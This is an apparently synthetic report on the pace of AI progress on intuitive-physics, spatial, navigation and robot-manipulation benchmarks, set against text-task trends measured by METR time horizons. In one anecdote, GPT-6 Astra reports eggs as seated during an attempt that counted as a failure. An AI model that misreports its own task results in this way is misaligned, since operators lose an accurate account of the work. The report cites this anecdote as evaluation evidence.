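# The pace of AI progress on spatial, physical and robotic benchmarks

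## What the benchmarks test and how a rate of progress is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track their improvement. From 2024 on, scores rose quickly on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and other work done in text. They mostly rose more slowly on tests that involve physical space, such as judging whether a filmed event is possible, finding the way through a building or moving an object with a robot arm. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how large this gap can be within one system. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports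 that the same model, when connected to three different real robots, failed to put a plug into a socket in all 11 attempts.

The gap was wide until August 2026 and has since narrowed unevenly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which tracks a leaderboard of robot-control systems, reports that the leader's odds of outscoring an older reference system grew by a factor of 2.4 in the year to August and by a factor of more than nine in the next three months. It also reports that the best language model still finished only about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark.

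### Four families of test

Tests of intuitive physics probe everyday expectations about objects, for instance that an object still exists when it is hidden, or that two solid objects cannot pass through each other. The method comes from psychology, where researchers time how long infants look at events that violate such expectations. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI with computer-generated films of around ten seconds. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick obstacle stands in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, so a film in which it rolls straight through is physically impossible. Without the obstacle, rolling straight on is possible. Each scene comes as two pairs of films, arranged so that the same motion is possible in one pair and impossible in the other. This is meant to block shortcuts, which are ways to answer correctly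 without the ability being tested.

Researchers ask a multimodal model, which is a language model that also takes images or video as input, whether the film is plausible. A video-prediction model cannot answer questions, so researchers have it forecast how the film will continue and treat the size of its error as a measure of surprise. The error should be larger for the impossible film.

Spatial reasoning tests consist of questions about the layout of a place. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real interiors. One question is how many metres apart the keyboard and the TV are. Nobody can be expected to give such a number exactly, so an answer earns a tenth of a point for each of ten error tolerances it meets, from 50% down to 5%. If the true distance is 3 metres, an answer of 3.5 earns 0.7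 points.

In navigation tests, a model has to reach a place in a building it has not seen before. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced Room-to-Room, which gives the model written directions, 29 words long on average, to follow through images of real buildings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (2020) reprints a set of directions that begins, "Head indoors and take the hallway to the living room."

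Manipulation means moving objects with a robot's arm or hand, in simulation or in a real room. One of the simulated tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is to take a dish from a table and put it in a dishwasher. An attempt succeeds if the dish ends up resting in the rack and the robot's hands are away from it.

Manipulation benchmarks often publish two scores. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. A partial-credit score also rewards completed parts of a task, so it is usually higher. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, got 71.0 out of 100 from Artificial Analysis with partial credit, but it fully succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes an attempt in which GPT-6 Astra moved all four eggs from a basket into a holder and reported that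 they were seated. The attempt earned some partial credit but counted as a failure. Averages over tasks can also hide large differences between tasks. Every model that Artificial Analysis tried walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

### What controls the robot

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Language models were first used in robotics to plan tasks, not to control movement. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google's SayCan system of 2022 used a language model to break a job like cleaning up a spill into steps (get a rag, go to the spill), while other software worked out the movements. The next year, Google researchers took a language model that could already process images and trained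 it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output the gripper's position and rotation as a string of numbers. They called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot policy built from a model with broad knowledge of the world.

GPT-6 Astra made a different arrangement competitive, known here as general model as controller, in which a general language model chooses the robot's movements itself. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for it. There must be no learned policy between the language model and the robot, and the testers must not fine-tune the model's weights for the robot or the task. Ordinary geometry software may still convert a target position for the gripper into joint movements. The second condition applies only to the testers and does not restrict what a company put into its model before release, which outsiders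 mostly cannot see.

These scores don't necessarily measure speed. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. These pauses don't affect the score in a simulation that waits while the model computes, but they may make the task impossible on a real robot.

### Points, odds and time

Whether progress counts as slow depends on how it is measured. The usual measure is the change in percentage points, which is the new score minus the old one. This is easy to read, but it makes progress near 0% or 100% look smaller than it is.

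The reason is the shape of the curve that scores tend to follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C stands for the capability of the model, D for the difficulty of the benchmark, and α for a slope that depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. This is an S-shaped curve. While C is far below D, the model scores near 0% and can improve a lot with hardly any visible effect. Once C is far above D, the score sits near 100% and further improvement is just as hard to see.

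The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. Under the formula above, the logarithm of the odds equals α(C − D), so it rises in a straight line with capability. An equal step in capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, wherever on the curve the model started.

| Rise in success rate | Gain in points | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
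|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | 19 | 0.01 | 0.25 | about 25 |
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 9 | 19 | about 2 |

The rise from 50% to 75% is the largest of these in percentage points, but it triples the odds, while the rise from 1% to 20% multiplies them by about 25.

Equal gains in percentage points can be very different gains in odds, as two results from autumn 2026 show. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 manipulation tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.88% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and 22.48% for GPT-6 Astra. On Ember-0, where a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks, GPT-6 Astra reached 19.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Both gains are 21.6 percentage points, but the odds of success rose about 33-fold on RoboDojo and not quite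 threefold on Ember-0.

Odds also have weaknesses. Near zero they are very sensitive to luck. Going from one success in 100 attempts to two roughly doubles the odds but may mean nothing, and if the starting score is exactly zero, the ratio cannot be computed. The slope α differs between benchmarks, so a tenfold gain in odds on one need not reflect the same improvement as a tenfold gain on another. Odds are a poor guide to usefulness too. A robot that improves from a 1% success rate to 20% multiplies its odds by about 25 but still fails too often to be useful in a kitchen, whereas improving from 90% to 95% only about doubles the odds but halves the number of failures that somebody has to clean up.

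Playground's index uses the odds that one policy outscores another on the same benchmark, so a ninefold rise in those odds does not mean that robots succeed nine times as often.

Progress can also be measured in time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. This scale has no maximum, which suits fast-moving fields, but the estimates are rough. METR (2026) says the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The measure also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for the model. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that this held well for competitive programming but hardly at all for questions about videos. The assumption also seems to fit robot tasks poorly. Pushing a plug into a socket takes a person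 a few seconds. Playing a whole melody on a toy piano takes longer, but it was among the easier tasks that Artificial Analysis gave the models it tested.

### Chance, people and ceilings

A raw score means little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing would earn. The chance level is 25% on a question with four equally likely options, 50% on IntPhys 2, and practically zero for loading a dishwasher. The best multimodal model that Bordes and colleagues tested on IntPhys 2 in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 55.6% of the time, which is only about 11% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Odds also need a correction for chance before anyone compares them across benchmarks, because a coin toss on IntPhys 2 already has odds of 1.

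Guessing can beat chance if it favors common answers. Yang and colleagues calculated that a model would average 34.0 on VSI-Bench by always giving the most frequent answer for each type of question. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports a much higher average, 55.0, for OpenAI's GPT-5. On counting objects, however, GPT-5 scored 53.3, below the 62.1 it would have got by always giving the most frequent answer.

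Human performance is the other common reference point. People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 VSI-Bench questions and 96% on IntPhys 2. A human baseline shows how hard a test is for people, but it isn't the maximum score. GPT-5 beat the human average at estimating object size, 73.3 to 60.4, but trailed it on relative direction, 48.7 to 95.8. An overall score "close to human" could come from almost any mix of results above and below the human average.

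A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. It distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where the top models are also statistically indistinguishable but score well below the maximum. Both look like a flat line on a chart, but a saturated benchmark has little room left to show progress, whereas stagnation may mean that the models are stuck or that the test is too noisy to register their gains.

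Researchers usually respond to saturation with a harder test, on which the same models score lower. One version of V-JEPA, a video-prediction model from Meta, scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys and 53.8% on IntPhys 2. A chart of the best intuitive physics score that switched from the old test to the new one would show a sharp drop, even though the model had not changed.

Level and rate are therefore separate questions, and a field can be far behind others while improving just as fast. In mid-2025, METR estimated that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks but growing at similar rates, while self-driving was improving more slowly. Rates also change, so a year without progress doesn't mean the next will be the same. On robot tasks that demand precision, Playground found no measurable progress between August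 2025 and August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds within three months.

### Three explanations and what would count against them

The internet holds an enormous amount of text and code but very little data on which movements make a gripper succeed. If scarce data is the cause of the slow pace, scores should rise where demonstrations are plentiful, and rise again as more are collected. The explanation fails if scores jump without new relevant data, or stay flat in a domain that has plenty. The jump in scores in autumn 2026 may not count against it, because companies do not publish everything they train on. Playground believes that they have been fine-tuning their models specifically for robot use, because the newest leading models control robots much better than their coding scores would predict, but it concedes that public results cannot yet establish the cause.

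A second account starts from Yang and colleagues' observation that the people who took their test had years of experience of the physical world, while the models had only two-dimensional digital data such as internet videos. The strong version is that no amount of watching can replace acting. If so, models trained without a body should stay below human level across these tests, however much text and video they take in, and a single such model that reached human level would refute the claim. The weaker version, that a body merely makes learning more efficient, is more plausible but rules out much less.

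A robot that acts also collects data, so it is easy to confuse the need for a body with a shortage of data. Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control, often to record training examples, helps distinguish the two. If a model lacks only data, it should be able to learn from recordings of movements that someone else directed, but those recordings should not be enough if it has to act for itself.

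The remaining possible explanation for slow progress is the design of the benchmarks. A step budget, the maximum number of actions a robot may take before an attempt counts as failed, can cut off a robot that was about to correct its mistake. Ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys can lower the score of a model that has the ability being tested. If bad design explains the slow progress, fixing it should raise scores on the physical tests by more than similar fixes would raise them on tests of mathematics or code. Scores that hardly change after the fixes would be evidence against this explanation. Some fixes may even widen the gap to text tasks, because closing off shortcuts tends to lower scores.

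## How fast text tasks improve, and METR's comparison across domains

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published the model's scores alongside those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of the benchmarks involve only text: FrontierMath Tier 4, Terminal-Bench (jobs done by typing commands into a computer) and GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions). The scores in the table come from OpenAI, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

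| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | about 8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | about 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 | about 1.4 |

The same step from one model to the next multiplied the odds of success by eight on one test and by less than one and a half on another. GPQA Diamond is close to saturation, and a few faulty questions could account for much of the remaining error. FrontierMath Tier 4 also leaves little room for improvement now that a model has scored 97.6%. The gap between text and robotics can look large or small depending on which benchmark is chosen to represent text.

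METR's time horizon avoids part of this difficulty, because a harder set of tasks can extend the scale without restarting it.

### From human working hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from software engineering and machine-learning research. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. In a task that takes about an hour, the person works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. The longest tasks take a working day or more.

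METR first hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and timed them on the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers estimated the length.

Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a threshold set at human performance.

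The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. With p for the probability of success, t for the human time and h for the model's time horizon, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so the odds are 1 and the model succeeds half the time, which is why h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For METR's software tasks, β is roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks.

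Another result in the same paper allows a rough check on that slope. Kwa and colleagues also found that the length of task models complete 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A 50% success rate means odds of 1, and an 80% rate means odds of 4. If making the task five times shorter raises the odds from 1 to 4, β is about 0.6.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon describe the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate does not apply equally to every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and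 was inconsistent on the rest.

### From seven months to under four

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Across the models in between, Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. There were already signs of faster growth, as the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days and o3 lay clearly above the long-run trend.

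In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks. The long-run doubling time was 196 days with both sets, but METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models, so the two trends share some data. By May, the larger set was also becoming too easy for the models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used new and harder tasks. It reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the horizons of public models reached up to 27 hours. At that pace a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month pace.

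The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues point out that tasks of equal human length vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a task set that happens to be easy raises the estimates for all models together and leaves the trend about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reaches a similar conclusion by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. No one has tested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time too.

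The acceleration may also not extend to all text tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, and a computer can check answers in them automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts). Epoch AI cautions that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. So the 3.6 months is best read as the pace in the areas improving fastest.

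### What a doubling is worth in odds

Robot benchmarks mostly report success rates on a fixed set of tasks, and few measure how long people take to do them. Converting the doubling time for software tasks into a gain in the odds of success on a fixed task makes it easier to compare the two fields.

In the formula above, doubling h while t stays fixed raises log₂ h by 1 and the logarithm of the odds by β. The odds therefore grow by a factor of e^β, or about 1.8 when β is 0.6. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 3.33 doublings a year, so the odds grow by a factor of e^(0.6 × 3.33), or about 7.4, each year.

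| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Odds on a fixed task, multiplied per year by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 | about 37 |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | about 7 |
| 6 months | 2 | about 3.3 |
| 7 months | 1.7 | about 2.8 |
| 20 months | 0.6 | about 1.4 |

In a year, a gain of that size would raise models' success rate on a task from 10% to about 45%, from 50% to 88%, or from 90% to 98.5%. The yearly gain is very sensitive to the doubling time, because the doubling time is in an exponent. Roughly halving the doubling time, from seven months to 3.6, raises the yearly gain from less than threefold to more than sevenfold.

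The conversion also allows a rough comparison with Playground's index of robot policies.

The table rests on several assumptions, including that β stays the same as models improve. Within software, this assumption has decent support. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data from 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models, and found that using one slope for all models predicted held-out results better than using separate slopes on 11 of the 12 measures.

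The conversion also assumes that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time, and the same paper gives this less support. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the relationship. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for AI than a two-minute one. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The conversion overstates the gain in odds while a model crosses the flat stretch. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, was inside it. The models of late 2026 are far beyond it, so this problem has little effect on the sevenfold figure.

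Outside software, the assumption most likely to fail is that human time predicts difficulty at all. β may also differ between domains. With a β of 0.3 instead of 0.6, a 3.6-month doubling would multiply the odds by only 2.7 a year. For a robot benchmark without human times, β cannot be measured. It is safer to convert only the software trend into odds and leave the robot results in their original units.

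### The same yardstick in other domains

In July 2025, METR extended its time-horizon measure beyond its own tasks to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were doubling every two to six months, so the trend that Kwa and colleagues had found was not limited to their tasks. By the conversion above, that range corresponds to a threefold to 37-fold yearly gain in odds. The spread in rates within text is thus about as wide as the gap people usually imagine between text and the physical world.

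Operating a computer through its screen is a useful intermediate case because it requires a model to see and act but not to physically move anything. Time horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, a gap of five to seven doublings. If horizons in both domains double every four months, computer use stays about two years behind.

Raw scores from the same period also show the low level. Epoch AI notes that people scored about 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. Models that could often complete an hour of programming failed more than half of these much shorter tasks. By September 2026, OpenAI was testing on a successor, OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit and took about 40 minutes per task. The two AI scores come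 from different tests and can't be read as a trend, but computer use clearly improved beyond its 2025 level.

Self-driving was the slow domain in METR's comparison, with an estimated doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's system. That is more than five times the 3.6 months METR later reported for software. If the software slope (β = 0.6) applied to driving, the odds of success would rise by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, but METR used a different method for driving, and there is no evidence that the slope applies. The estimate also covers only one company's product, up to mid-2025. It shows that a physical skill can improve slowly for years even with heavy funding. It is weaker evidence about robot arms, because a car has to perceive its surroundings and react in time but is meant to avoid contact with objects, while manipulation consists almost entirely of such contact.

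METR found that video length hardly predicted how difficult questions about videos were, which suggests that the method does not work for them at all. A film's running time does not measure the work involved in answering a question about it. Someone asked what colour the getaway car was can skip to the chase, and the answer is in principle no harder to find because the film lasts two hours. A longer programming job, by contrast, usually contains more steps that depend on one another, and each of them can go wrong.

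This matters for most tests of physical understanding. People can answer items on IntPhys 2 and VSI-Bench quickly, whether the items are easy or hard for a model, so a time horizon would be of little use for either benchmark.

### Tidy tasks and untidy ones

METR warned that its sample of domains might be biased towards fast progress. Researchers tend to build a benchmark when they expect models to start improving on it soon. A test on which every model would score zero for the next five years is of little use, so few people build one, and its domain is left out of the comparison. Similarly, few robotics teams enter a benchmark that nobody can yet solve at all.

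A related objection, made in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), is that automatically scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Naam compared horizons inferred from benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on the use of AI in their own research. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

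Earlier evidence supports the first of these findings, which concerns the level. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task, and models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length. They also tested models on real problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these as the code's maintainers did, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A horizon in hours therefore refers to the time a capable newcomer would need, not the time an insider would.

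In the 2025 data, success rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which is harder to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Naam's growth figures cover only four months at one company, a short period for inferring a trend, but they come from real use of much stronger models. It is quite possible that both are right and that messier work has started to lag since 2025.

The comparison with robots is fairly clearly biased in favor of software, which has advantages beyond the abundance of text. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes how developers can copy a software environment, run many copies in parallel, reset them and replay what happened, and it argues that physical robots weaken all the conditions that helped digital agents. In a real robot benchmark, objects slip, the light changes and there is no automatic reset, so the tasks are more like messy software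 work than tidy software work. Setting robot scores against METR's headline trend therefore compares messy physical tasks with tidy digital ones. Some of the difference in level would probably remain if the physical tasks were replaced with equally messy software tasks.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use the copy of METR's July 2025 cross-domain study (S5). According to the researcher's note, the tool refused access to the study and indicated that it should not be used or sought elsewhere. I saw no answer to the request for confirmation. I took the study's figures from your brief and the earlier section, so this section lacks METR's method for self-driving, its detailed video results and the status of RLBench. I can add these if you confirm that the copy may be used.

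## Intuitive physics and prediction from video

In tests of intuitive physics, a model either watches a video and judges whether the event in it could happen, or watches the beginning of a video and generates what comes next. Judging is easier in one respect, because a single impossible detail settles the answer, while a generated continuation has to show the right event in the right place at the right time. By February 2025, the best model had a nearly perfect score on the older judgment test, but it scored close to chance on a harder version released a few months later. The best score for generating continuations roughly doubled between January 2025 and June 2026.

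### Surprise as a measurement

Psychologists use a method called violation of expectation to study what infants understand about physics before they can answer questions. They show an infant two scenes that differ in only one respect. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out on the other side or never reappears. If infants look longer when the ball never reappears, psychologists count this as surprise, which suggests that infants expect hidden objects to continue to exist. However, infants may look longer for other reasons, such as preferring one picture to the other. Experimenters reduce this risk by first showing ordinary scenes until the infant is used to the display.

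Riochet and colleagues brought the method to AI in 2018 with IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-generated videos in matched sets. The best-known result on it comes from *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), which tested Meta's V-JEPA. This model learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos, without being taught any physics or trained to spot impossible events.

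V-JEPA has two parts. An encoder turns a stretch of film into a representation, which is a set of numbers that summarizes what is in it. A predictor then estimates the representation of a part that the researchers have hidden. To measure surprise, they let the model process some frames, have it predict the representation of the next few, and then run the encoder on the frames that really follow:

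surprise = distance between the predicted and the actual representation

They repeat this throughout the film. In each matched pair, the film with the higher surprise counts as the model's choice for the impossible one. A film without a partner is harder to classify, because some films are difficult to predict even when nothing odd happens. For single films, the maximum surprise worked better than the average, probably because a violation is brief and averaging dilutes it.

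V-JEPA predicts representations instead of pixels, which has the advantage that its encoder can learn to leave out unpredictable detail. A model that predicts pixels is penalized for every detail it gets wrong, even an irrelevant flicker of light.

V-JEPA identified the physically impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, where guessing gives 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only 1,289 hours of video scored high, and 128 hours were enough to beat chance. On IntPhys's private test videos, V-JEPA matched or exceeded people on every property tested, and both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

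This counts against the strong claim that understanding objects requires a body, since V-JEPA was trained only on video. But it did less well on two other sets of paired films, scoring 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. On GRASP, it scored 98% at judging whether an object has enough support, but showed no significant advantage over untrained networks on solidity and collisions. The untrained networks scored 58% on the support films, so those films contain some cue unrelated to physics. Garrido and colleagues also chose the length of film context that gave the best score for each model and property, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

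### The harder test

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because the original IntPhys had become too easy for models like V-JEPA. It covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden (permanence), keep their shape and structure (immutability), move along unbroken paths (continuity) and do not pass through one another (solidity). The scenes are far more realistic than in the original, with shadows, textures and cluttered backgrounds. The critical object always goes out of view for a while, either behind an obstacle or because the camera turns away and back.

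The main set has 1,012 films. A held-out set has another 344, with moving cameras and complex scenes, and its answers are private.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
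| People | no figure | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The two Gemini models were close to chance on the old test as well, so the extra difficulty of IntPhys 2 cannot explain their low scores. The video predictors did well on the old test but not on IntPhys 2, where the scenes are more realistic. V-JEPA 2, which Meta also used to plan robot movements, did worse than its predecessor on the old test and slightly better on the new one.

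Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the reason. The predictors process 16 to 32 frames at a time, which must cover both the moment before the object disappears and the moment it should return. Spacing the frames further apart covers more time but makes the motion jerky. Camera movement alone does not explain the drop, because scores were also near chance when the camera stood still.

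The multimodal models may have struggled partly because of how they receive the videos. Gemini's software passed on only one frame per second. The researchers stretched the videos to give the model more frames, but most models they tested did worse with more frames. The wording of the instructions also mattered a lot. To compensate, the main-set scores use each model's best result from about a dozen runs with different settings, while the human score is a majority vote of three people. If anything, the comparison on the main set favors the models.

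These results do not cover the models of late 2026. A search found no IntPhys 2 scores for those models, so it is unknown whether the test is still hard. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* accepts new submissions and keeps the held-out answers private, which should make it hard to get a high score by memorization.

The only gain that can be calculated is between two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it is so small that there may have been no improvement. The held-out score rose by 4.0 points, and the raw odds of a right answer grew by a factor of about 1.2. After a correction for chance, the score rises from 4.2% to 12.2% of the way from guessing to perfect, and the odds calculated from those figures more than triple. With 344 films, however, the margin of error on each score is about five points either way.

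### Questions that need two right answers

A multimodal model can often answer a question about a video while making little use of the video itself. If the answer to most questions about a dropped glass is "it breaks", a model trained on a lot of text about glasses will do well. Krojer and colleagues designed MVPBench, short for Minimal Video Pairs, to prevent this shortcut. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes it as 55,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, robots handling objects and scenes like those used in infant research. Each question comes with two nearly identical videos that have different correct answers.

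*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that a pair counts only if the model is right about both films. With two possible answers, a model that ignores the films and relies on the wording of the question gives the same answer twice, so it is right on half the films and none of the pairs. Guessing at random on each film gets 25% of the pairs, so this shortcut scores below chance here, although it would match chance under ordinary scoring.

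In 2025, the best model got 40.2% of pairs right and people got 92.9%. Scoring by pairs gives a lower score than IntPhys 2 would give for the same answers. If errors on the two films in a pair were independent, the model's score would correspond to about 63% of single films and the human score to about 96%. The gap is still large, but the 40.2% is not directly comparable with scores from tests that count films one at a time. These figures are more than a year old and don't cover current models.

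*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) uses matched items to test whether 112 multimodal models can tell if a physical quantity stays the same when something is transformed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, was right in 94% of cases where the quantity stayed the same but in only 44% of those where it changed. GPT-5 scored 91% and 36%. People scored above 98% on both. A benchmark made only of unchanged quantities would have put the two models close to people. They seem to have learned that such quantities usually stay the same, without reliably checking each case.

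### Producing the next five seconds

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues tested prediction directly by filming 66 real experiments. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one experiment, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. In another, either a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. The unusual setups make it harder for a model to succeed by repeating something from its training videos.

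Each film lasts eight seconds. A video generator gets the first three seconds, or only their last frame if it cannot take video as input, usually with a written description of the scene. It then has to generate the remaining five seconds. In the domino film, the generated part begins after the first domino has tipped but before it touches the second.

Software then compares the generated film with the real one on four measures. The simplest, spatial overlap, marks every pixel where something moved at any time and calculates

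overlap = area that moved in both films / area that moved in either film

If 100 pixels move in each film and 60 of them move in both, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. A second measure compares the films frame by frame, so motion at the wrong moment doesn't count as overlap. A third accounts for how much motion there was at each spot as well as where it occurred, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. The fourth is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two films.

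The researchers filmed every experiment twice. Because real events do not repeat exactly, the spatial overlap between the two takes averaged only 0.68. They scaled the combined score so that a second real take would get 100. The best generator in January 2025, Google's VideoPoet, got 29.5.

The paper is known mainly for comparing physical accuracy with realism. Motamed and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. OpenAI's Sora made the most convincing videos, which Gemini identified only 55.6% of the time, barely above chance. Sora also had the lowest physics score, 10.0. In a video from another generator, Runway Gen 3, each frame looks fine on its own, but when a burning match touches water, a candle appears from nowhere and the match lights it.

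Across the eight models, there was no statistically significant relation between realism and physics score, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate one. Sora's physics score was low partly because it often cut to another shot when the instructions specified a fixed camera, which lowered its results on some of the measures. It is safer to conclude only that a video can look real and still be physically wrong, because the data are too thin to establish that the two qualities are unrelated in general.

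### Progress on Physics-IQ

The table gives the best direct scores on the original scale. A Physics-IQ score measures similarity, not success rate, so "odds" here only means the score divided by its distance from 100.

| Input | January 2025 | June 2026 | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three seconds | VideoPoet, 29.5 | Cosmos 3 Super, 59.7 | 30.2 | about 3.5 |
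| One frame | Runway Gen 3, 22.8 | Cosmos 3 Super, 43.8 | 21.0 | about 2.6 |

The June figures come from *Cosmos 3* (2026), which presents a family of Nvidia models. With three seconds of video as input, the odds grew about 2.4-fold per year. That is a little below the yearly gain for software tasks at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, and far below the sevenfold gain at the pace of late 2026.

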